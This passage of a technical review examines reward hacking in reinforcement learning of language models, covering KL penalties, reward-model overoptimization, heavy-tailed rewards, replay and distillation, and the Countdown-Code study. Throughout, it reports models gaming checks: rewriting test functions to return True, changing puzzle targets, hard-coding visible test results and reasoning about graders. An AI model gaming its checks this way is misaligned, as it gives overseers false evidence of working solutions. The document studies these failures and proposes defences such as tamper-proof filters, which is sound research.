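Beigi and colleagues then took a model that hacked in 40 per cent of its answers and trained it on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but the combined score hardly changed. When the flawed grader returned after 80 steps, hacking reached 25 per cent in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Beigi and colleagues link this faster return to the ability the model retained. The remaining 3 per cent hacking rate could also explain much of it, since in the plain growth equation it takes 39 units of time to rise from 3 per cent to one half, but 1,013 to rise there from 0.1 per cent.

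This return differs from the one in Phi and Llama because here the researchers stopped rewarding a working exploit and then rewarded it again. Nobody has asked Wu and Tang's models Beigi and colleagues' questions during the honest phase, which would test whether those models were learning about the grader. Model size may matter. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored low on the questions and hacked in only 8 per cent of answers, while the 7-billion-parameter version hacked in 48 per cent. Wu and Tang tracked the three phases only in models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and only with write access they had deliberately granted.

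Much larger models also learn to reason about grading, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". OpenAI reports that o3 and newer models did this more often as reinforcement learning progressed. But according to a passage quoted in the critical post *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, successful reward hacking stayed very low over the same stretch of training, so a model that reasons more about its grader does not necessarily exploit it more.

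## Keeping the policy close to its starting model

Penalties on detected hacks and on suspicious activations work only if developers can recognise an exploit. A KL penalty does not require this, because it discourages every move away from the reference model (usually the starting model), whether towards an exploit or a better solution.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the KL divergence of the policy π from the starting policy π₀ is

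KL = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

It is zero if the two policies are identical. With a penalty of weight b, training maximises

Σ π(y) · R(y) − b · KL

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, and add a constant λ that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

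R(y) − b · ( ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( R(y)/b ) / Z

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(R(y)/b), and Z is the sum of these products over all answers.

Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote its tests in about 0.09 per cent of answers. Suppose an exploit with this base rate earns 1 more unit of reward than any other answer. The penalized optimum then multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(1/b).

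| Penalty weight b | Odds multiplied by | Final share of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 95% |
| 0.1426 | 1,110 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |

The odds against the exploit start at 1,110 to 1, so its probability reaches one half when exp(1/b) = 1,110, which gives b = 1/ln(1,110), or about 0.14. Only the ratio of the reward gap to b matters, so if the gap were 3, the halfway point would be at b = 0.43.

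An equally rare correct solution that earns the same reward gets the same factor, so a weight of 0.2 would also hold it to 12 per cent. Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If a group of correct answers and a group of exploits that the grader accepts could swap roles, a regularizer that uses only the policy and the grader would make the same update either way. It therefore cannot guarantee fewer exploits without also risking correct answers.

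The penalty protects correct answers that are already common. If the model solves a problem in 20 per cent of its answers, correct answers start out 222 times as common as the exploit. When both earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps that ratio whatever the penalty's weight. If the model never solves a problem, only the exploit can become more common.

Some training methods, such as ProRL, periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Each replacement multiplies the exploit's odds at the optimum again. With b = 0.2, the exploit's probability would rise from 0.09 per cent to 12 per cent in the first round and to 95 per cent in the second, the same as in one round with b = 0.1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) derives this equivalence but finds that, in practice, resets led to a significantly higher true reward than a single round, so the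 result of a training run depends on more than the optimum.

The penalty also does little to slow an exploit's early growth. In the model with two behaviours, the plain gradient moves the policy's parameter at the rate

dθ/dt = p(1 − p) · (D − b·L)

where p is the exploit's probability, D is its reward advantage and L is how far the logarithm of its odds has risen since the start. At first L is zero, so the penalty has no effect. With D = 1 and b = 0.1, it lengthens the time to one half only from about 1,120 to 1,280 units. Rad and colleagues find a similar balance point in their equations for GRPO with a noisy grader. Any positive weight prevents a complete takeover by incorrect answers, but with a small enough weight the policy can end up arbitrarily close to one.

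### A penalty tied to the default persona

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested two kinds of KL penalty on the replaceable run_tests() function. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 200 updates, using a system prompt (a fixed instruction before each problem) describing the model as an expert Python programmer. They evaluated it with that prompt, no system prompt, a generic "helpful assistant" prompt, and a prompt forbidding reward hacking.

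| Training | Accuracy: programmer | Accuracy: no system prompt | Accuracy: helpful assistant | Accuracy: hacking forbidden | Hacking, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 39.3% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 42.0% | 38.9% | 39.6% | 0% |
| GRPO with persona penalty | 44.2% | 45.1% | 42.7% | 44.9% | 0–0.2% |

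Without a penalty, the hack rate reached 49.8 per cent under the training prompt and 53.6 per cent under the prompt that forbade hacking. The ordinary penalty stopped the hacking but left accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's.

The second penalty, *persona-preserving regularization*, is based on Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis that a model's default persona, the one it shows without a system prompt, also influences its behaviour under other prompts. An ordinary KL penalty compares the current and original models on the training prompts. Persona-preserving regularization instead has the current model answer the same problems without the system prompt, and compares the two models' token probabilities on those answers. The model can therefore change under the training prompt without a direct penalty, as long as its default behaviour stays much the same.

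When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of hacking, this kind of penalty mostly confined the behaviour to the training prompt. The hacking rate was 74.2 per cent under that prompt and averaged 10.7 per cent under others. Without the penalty, both figures were about 69 per cent. When the penalty was used in reinforcement learning, hacking almost disappeared, even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hacking under every prompt, so reinforcement learning has fewer hacks to sample and reward.

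The reported advantage over the ordinary penalty is 3.1 to 5.3 points of accuracy, depending on the prompt. The test set appears to have had 150 problems, so the difference is about five to eight problems. The results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 3.8 points. All four comparisons favour the persona penalty, but they are not independent evidence because they use the same trained models.

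The strength of the penalties may also explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues tried the persona penalty at four weights from 0.01 to 1 and found that larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. Even at 0.01, hacking stayed at or below 0.7 per cent under the four ordinary prompts, though it reached 7.6 per cent under a prompt that explained the loophole and encouraged its use. They report only one weight for the ordinary penalty, 0.05, but describe its result as the effect of "increasing the weight". A weaker ordinary penalty might have preserved more accuracy and still prevented hacking.

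According to the formula for the optimum, a weight of 0.05 should have been too small to prevent hacking. A hack earned 3 points more than a wrong answer, so the optimum would multiply its odds relative to a wrong answer by exp(60), and hacks would take over on every problem that the model could not solve. GRPO's rescaling of rewards does not remove the discrepancy, since it puts a lone success in a group of 16 about 4.1 above the other answers. Perhaps the actual weight was higher, or the penalty limited how hacking spread between problems through shared parameters, an effect the formula leaves out. A small weight was also enough to prevent the exploit in Qiu and colleagues' experiment on answer length. A run much longer than 200 updates would help show whether such penalties prevent an exploit or only delay it.

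### Overoptimization of a learned reward

KL penalties became common in training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. *Overoptimization* occurs when a policy's reward-model score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this without paying people to judge every answer. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to produce the "gold" scores. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

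The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the results for PPO fitted

gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. By this formula, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline began later. A larger policy did not overoptimize more, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

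For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the formula was d · (α − β·d). Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to existing data.

Gao and colleagues found that, across runs with different KL penalty weights, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting model, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", since it limits the damage from a faulty reward but does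 not correct the reward.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the proxy has learned from. If rewards under the starting policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the penalized optimum raises the average by σ²/b at a KL divergence of σ²/(2b²). The gain is therefore σ·√(2·KL). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, with M comparisons, the true gain can be at most

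σ · √( 2 · min( KL, ln(1 + 2aM) ) )

where a is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly ln(aM), moving further brings no guaranteed benefit and risks overoptimization. Ten times as much data extends this limit by only about 2.3. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of ln(M) fitted the gains closely, but Aouad and colleagues optimised the answers by best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting, not policy-gradient training.

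### When reward errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail more severely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that are the sum of an answer's true value and an error. A reward is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that, with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero.

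Suppose the chance of a reward error above t is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average reward by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Giving answers with errors above a million one time in 100,000 would add at least 10 with a divergence of about 0.0003, so the penalty would be smaller even though the gain is larger. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), giving answers with errors above 1,000 one time in a thousand would require a divergence of about 1.

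In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the policy's answers are the same as before, so their average true value may hardly change. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the optimum also no longer applies, because Z is infinite.

By contrast, if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the penalized optimum keeps rising as the penalty weight shrinks. Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues suspect that Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization because it didn't hold, since answers with large errors may also tend to be bad ones.

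The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will reach them. An ordinary training run is very unlikely to sample a one-in-a-billion answer. This failure also can't occur when rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an answer given once in a thousand times can add at most 0.001 to the average. The run_tests() exploit is a different problem because it has to become common to raise the average reward.

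Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores under one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha. Using the best of these in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore created heavy tails artificially. They raised the size of a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps their order but exaggerates the extremes. They then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores. With a KL penalty, the answers' scores from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

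They compared this with penalties based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has grown by a large factor. The version of order 2 is

ln( Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) )

If a policy raises the probability of some answers from one in a billion to one in a thousand, its order-2 Rényi divergence from the starting model is about 6.9, while its KL divergence is only 0.013. The stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

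The same difference appeared when the heavy tails were not artificial. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to find token sequences that a reward model overrates, even if the text is nonsense. Under the KL penalty, that model's score kept rising while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. Under the Rényi penalties, the second model's score levelled off. But they used a weight of 1 for every penalty, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or higher is never smaller than KL divergence. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which could also be achieved by giving the KL penalty a larger weight.

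## Distilled and replayed data as a way past the sampling limit

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to the answers it already gives, but outside data can teach it answers that it would almost never sample, much as a recording of human play helped an agent through Montezuma's Revenge. Developers of language models can use such data by training a model to imitate another model's answers (distillation), storing rollouts and training on them again, or adding outside answers to the groups from which GRPO calculates its update.

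Imitation raises the probability of every answer in the training set, regardless of its reward. Replay and mixing usually still use the policy gradient. Because that gradient is an average over the policy's own answers, it needs a correction when the answers come from another source.

### The importance ratio

The standard correction multiplies each answer's term in the update by the *importance ratio*

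w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer and μ is the probability that its source gave it. Suppose the policy writes a lookup table in 0.1 per cent of its answers to the median exercise, and a teacher model writes one in 50 per cent. Each of the teacher's lookup tables gets a ratio of 0.002. A batch of 16 teacher answers contains about eight of them, with a total weight of 0.016. On average, 16 of the policy's own answers would also contain 0.016 lookup tables.

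The ratio therefore removes the wait for a first sample but does not change the average update. Under the plain gradient, a behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.1 per cent and earns 1 more unit of reward than the alternative still needs 1,013 units of time to reach one half. Imitation has no ratio, so in the model with two behaviours, training only on examples of the rare one moves the parameter at the rate 1 − p, which is almost 1 at the start. The behaviour then reaches one half in 7.9 units of time if it starts at 0.1 per cent, and in 14.8 units if it starts at one in a million.

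Ratios for whole answers are also hard to work with, because they are products over tokens. If the policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1 per cent lower than the source did, the ratio for the whole answer is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Ratios can be very large when an answer is much more likely under the policy than under the source, and then a few answers dominate the update. Most methods for language models therefore use a separate ratio for each token, which biases the estimate but keeps the ratios manageable.

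PPO's clipping does not help a model learn from unlikely answers, because it does not raise a probability ratio as low as 0.002. It can even hinder learning from rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.13 per cent passes the clipping limit and loses its gradient, while one that starts at 90 per cent can never reach that limit. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measured this effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO. When the data were nearly on-policy, unlikely tokens produced much larger gradients than likely ones. As the data became more off-policy, clipping removed most of the unlikely tokens' contribution, and the likely tokens dominated.

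### LUFFY: one outside answer in each group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, in which each group of eight answers has seven from the model being trained and one from DeepSeek-R1. If all seven fail, the model would learn nothing from the group under GRPO alone, but the DeepSeek-R1 answer passes and gets an advantage of 0.875 (LUFFY does not divide by the standard deviation). If six of the seven pass, that answer's advantage falls to 0.125, so it counts for less as the model improves.

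LUFFY sets the source probability to 1 for every outside token, partly because the two models may split text into different tokens. The ratio is then the policy's probability for the token, π. With an advantage of 1, the gradient on the token's score is at most π(1 − π), which is tiny for an unlikely token. When Yan and colleagues used this ratio directly, the model improved quickly and then levelled off. They found that training mostly reinforced outside tokens that already had high probability, and the model's entropy collapsed.

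They therefore replaced the ratio r with r/(r + 0.1) and removed the clip for outside answers. The new function multiplies the update for very unlikely tokens by almost 10 and reduces it for tokens with a probability above about 22 per cent.

| Policy's probability for the token | Push with plain ratio | Push with LUFFY's ratio | Push from imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
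| 10% | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.082 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0098 | 0.999 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 1.0 |

Even after reshaping, the push on a rare token is proportional to the token's probability. In the model with two behaviours and a constant advantage of 1, a behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.1 per cent takes 1,013 units of time to reach 50 per cent without reshaping, about 127 with reshaping, and 7.9 with imitation.

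When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 45,000 problems, LUFFY averaged 50.1 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for on-policy training and 48.2 for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. On a set of hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B's reward fell to zero in on-policy training but rose steadily with LUFFY. Outside answers therefore helped when the model could learn nothing from its own samples.

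The comparison with imitation did not hold up. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two bugs in the software behind the imitation baselines. When the software processed a batch in several pieces, the more serious bug let only the first piece's gradient reach the optimizer. They repeated the experiments without the bugs.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
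|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY, repeated by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3 | 14.4 |

Even LUFFY's originally reported 50.1 is lower than the corrected score for imitation alone. The LUFFY results in the table come from single runs, but the gaps are far larger than the variation between the imitation runs. Limozin and colleagues point out that Llama, after imitation, began reinforcement learning with a training reward of about 60 per cent, whereas LUFFY never exceeded 30 per cent in 500 steps. This may be partly because the two methods differ in how strongly they push on unlikely tokens. The researchers did not test whether LUFFY would help a model that had already learned by imitation.

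On this evidence, plain imitation is the most effective of these ways to teach a model what it cannot yet do. It is also the least selective, because it has no reward term and updates the model most strongly on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

### Replaying stored rollouts

Replay gives a policy more than one chance to learn from a lucky success. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) store each rollout with the probabilities the policy gave its tokens at the time, and delete it once it is more than ten steps old. Each update uses all the new rollouts that carry a signal and half as many old ones, with a clipped ratio for each token. Clipping limits the influence of old rollouts, but the researchers acknowledge that the update is still biased.

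The method draws each rollout with a probability proportional to the square root of the absolute value of its advantage. It therefore draws a lone success in a group of 16 about 3.9 times as often as any one of the 15 failures. On five mathematics benchmarks, replay raised the average score by 0.6 points for Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and by 1.7 points for one with 4 billion. The 1.7-point gain is the least certain, because that model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs.

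These rollouts are at most ten steps old, so they contain little that the current policy could not produce. Other methods use older answers. *RLEP* (2025) adds successful answers from an earlier training run to each group. Its formula divides by the answer's probability under the model just before the update, not under the model that generated it, so the ratio starts at 1 however unlikely the answer is. This strongly reinforces rare answers but biases the gradient. *ExGRPO* (2025) corrects for the source model's probabilities and reshapes this correction much as LUFFY does. It begins replay only once the model solves a set share of the problems in a batch, so that the stored answers are better.

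d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, drop the ratio altogether. They work with tasks that have several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and with a checker that can tell the solutions apart. Their method, Re:Max, stores one example of each solution the first time it appears and then trains the model to imitate all the stored examples equally. This keeps common solutions from crowding out rare ones that earn the same reward.

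On a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90 per cent compared with a variant of GRPO, and the model's correct answers covered 1.9 times as many solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues note that replay can keep only what sampling has found. It would also keep exploits. If the checker accepted a lookup table as a distinct solution, a single sample of it would be enough for Re:Max to train the model on it as often as on the correct program.

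### What a finished run leaves in its rollouts

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every rollout from a 1,000-step run and tried to train a fresh copy of the starting model on them. They first repeated the original updates in the same order. The copy improved briefly, but by step 100 its accuracy on MATH-500 had fallen almost to zero. With ratios capped at 2, the copy followed the original run until about step 600, and then its accuracy dropped sharply.

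The baseline causes this, because it is harmless on average only while a policy trains on its own answers. Once the copy differs slightly from the model that wrote the stored answers, subtracting the baseline pushes the copy away from all of them, right or wrong. This increases the difference, which makes the push stronger at the next step.

Imitation corrects such differences instead. Sheng and colleagues trained another copy to imitate all the stored answers, including the wrong ones, with one update per batch and no rewards. Its accuracy followed the original run closely, with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. The copy often did not need the whole history. On a set of logic puzzles, repeatedly imitating the last batch alone reduced the gap between the starting model and the trained one from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller Qwen model also learned from the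 larger model's rollouts.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding better answers, and that learning from those answers takes comparatively little. They did not study exploits, but their method does not depend on the answers being good. If a run ended with an exploit in 99 per cent of its rollouts, training a new model to imitate the last batch should teach it to use the exploit about as often, even without access to the flawed grader.

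### Starting from part of an answer

A stored answer can also serve as a starting point. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled a model on very hard problems until it had solved each one once. They then gave it each problem with the beginning of that solution and let it write the rest. Training updated the model only on what it wrote itself, so the data stayed on-policy and needed no importance ratio. In their examples, accuracy stayed near zero until the given part included a key idea, then jumped.

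The model also got better at solving the problems from scratch. It needed half as much computation as imitation followed by reinforcement learning to reach the same training reward, even counting the computation used to find the first solutions. This seems to conflict with Limozin and colleagues' result, but they had about 46,000 answers from a stronger model, while Setlur and colleagues had one answer per problem, written by the model itself. Imitating so few answers made the model's output less varied, which hurt later exploration.

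The model did not automatically adopt the strategy in the given text and could learn to reject a poor one, but that protection depends on the reward. If the given text began an exploit that the grader accepted, training would reward the model for finishing it.

### Countdown-Code: a teacher that sometimes cheats

*Countdown-Code* tests what happens when a teacher's answers include exploits. The model receives and returns two files. One contains an arithmetic puzzle's numbers, its target and a blank for an expression, and the other contains the function that checks the expression. The model can solve the puzzle honestly, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the function so that it always returns True. A separate calculation, not used in training, compares the expression with the original puzzle.

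OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 answers as training data. When it could not find a solution, it sometimes cheated, for instance by rewriting the test. The researchers followed common practice and kept every answer that passed, which left 15,599. But they used the test in the returned files, so the filter accepted the hacks too. About 187 of the remaining answers (1.2 per cent) were hacks. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen answers would have a 30 per cent chance of seeing no hacks.

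Without this data, only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack during GRPO. The researchers then trained the resistant models to imitate the 15,599 answers before the same reinforcement learning. These models still almost never hacked when GRPO began, but several learned to within 100 steps. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3 per cent of its answers when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0 per cent with ordinary sampling.

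A small rise in the base rate can have this effect. In the plain growth equation, an exploit that starts at 1.2 per cent takes 91 units of time to reach 50 per cent, while one that starts at 0.01 per cent takes about 10,000. Imitation therefore only has to make the exploit common enough for reinforcement learning to amplify it.

However, imitation was not enough for every model. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 per cent. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they did not test it.

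The best evidence that the hacks were responsible comes from an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the researchers removed the hacks from the data and repeated the same training, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried.

### Which exploit the model used

The two models the researchers examined most closely cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had imitated o4-mini, changed the test file in every hack when it chose the most likely tokens. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had only reinforcement learning, always changed the target and never the test file. The models also differ in size, so the comparison is not clean, but o4-mini had used the larger model's exploit in the training data.

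Both models were given a puzzle with the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, which can be solved as 83 − 96/6 − 10. The larger model wrote that it could find no valid solution and would override the test so that any expression would pass. The smaller one tried a few calculations, settled on one that gave 175, and changed the target to match. In its reasoning, it described this as getting as close to the target as possible, so changing the target may have started as a clumsy way of giving up.

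The cheating also spread to other tasks, in a different form. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the researchers let the models see up to three test cases. A second language model then checked the answers that passed these tests for cheating. The share it flagged rose from 3 per cent for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38 per cent after imitation and reinforcement learning. These answers typically hard-coded the visible results instead of replacing the test. Imitation seems to have entrenched the exploit on the original task, while the model learned a more general tendency to write whatever passes the visible tests.

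### Five, ten and twenty per cent

The researchers also varied the share of hacks in a smaller training set of 2,000 answers, replacing honest answers with hacks to reach 5, 10 or 20 per cent. In all three of the 3-billion-parameter models they tested, hacking began latest with the 5 per cent mixture. Llama-3.2-3B still reached a hacking rate of about 80 per cent with every mixture. With the 5 per cent mixture, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 per cent and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40 per cent, compared with 45 to 52 per cent for both at the higher shares.

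*Countdown-Code* attributes the difference to the share of hacks rather than their number. The test alone cannot separate the two, because in a training set of fixed size a larger share also means more hacks. In a better comparison, Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20 per cent after training on some 187 hacks among 15,599 answers, but reached about 80 per cent after training on 100 hacks among 2,000. This suggests that the share matters more, although the larger set also contained far more honest answers.

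Honest examples may offer some protection against hacking. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked in about 60 per cent of answers after reinforcement learning alone, three times its rate with the 5 per cent mixture. The 1,900 honest answers may have lowered the rate by teaching the model to solve more puzzles, which would reduce the credit for each hack.

### What a filter would have to check

Outside data gives a policy access to more solutions, both good and bad. Training on the o4-mini answers taught the models to solve puzzles, but it also taught some of them an exploit that they had not found on their own. The filter could not separate the exploit from real solutions because it used the same test that the exploit defeats.

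A better filter would evaluate each expression against the numbers and target in the original prompt, using a copy of the test that the answer cannot change. This would remove every hack as the researchers define it, but it would keep answers that solve the puzzle but also rewrite the check. Wong and colleagues' screening experiments suggest that such answers can be enough to bring hacking back, so the filter should also compare the returned files with the originals and reject any change outside the blank.

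Ordinary programming tasks rarely have an exact check like this. Hidden test cases would catch a lookup table that covers only the visible examples, if they run where the answer cannot alter them. They would also reject genuine attempts that have bugs, but losing those does little harm in a dataset meant for imitation. Stored rollouts need the same checks. This includes failed rollouts if a method such as Sheng and colleagues' imitates them, because a failed attempt to rewrite a test still shows a model how to begin.

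Developers run these checks only once on a fixed dataset, whereas a penalty requires a detector at every training step. But filtering doesn't fix the flaw in the reward. Two of the eight models learned to exploit it without any of o4-mini's answers, so developers who filter the data still have to watch for exploits during reinforcement learning.
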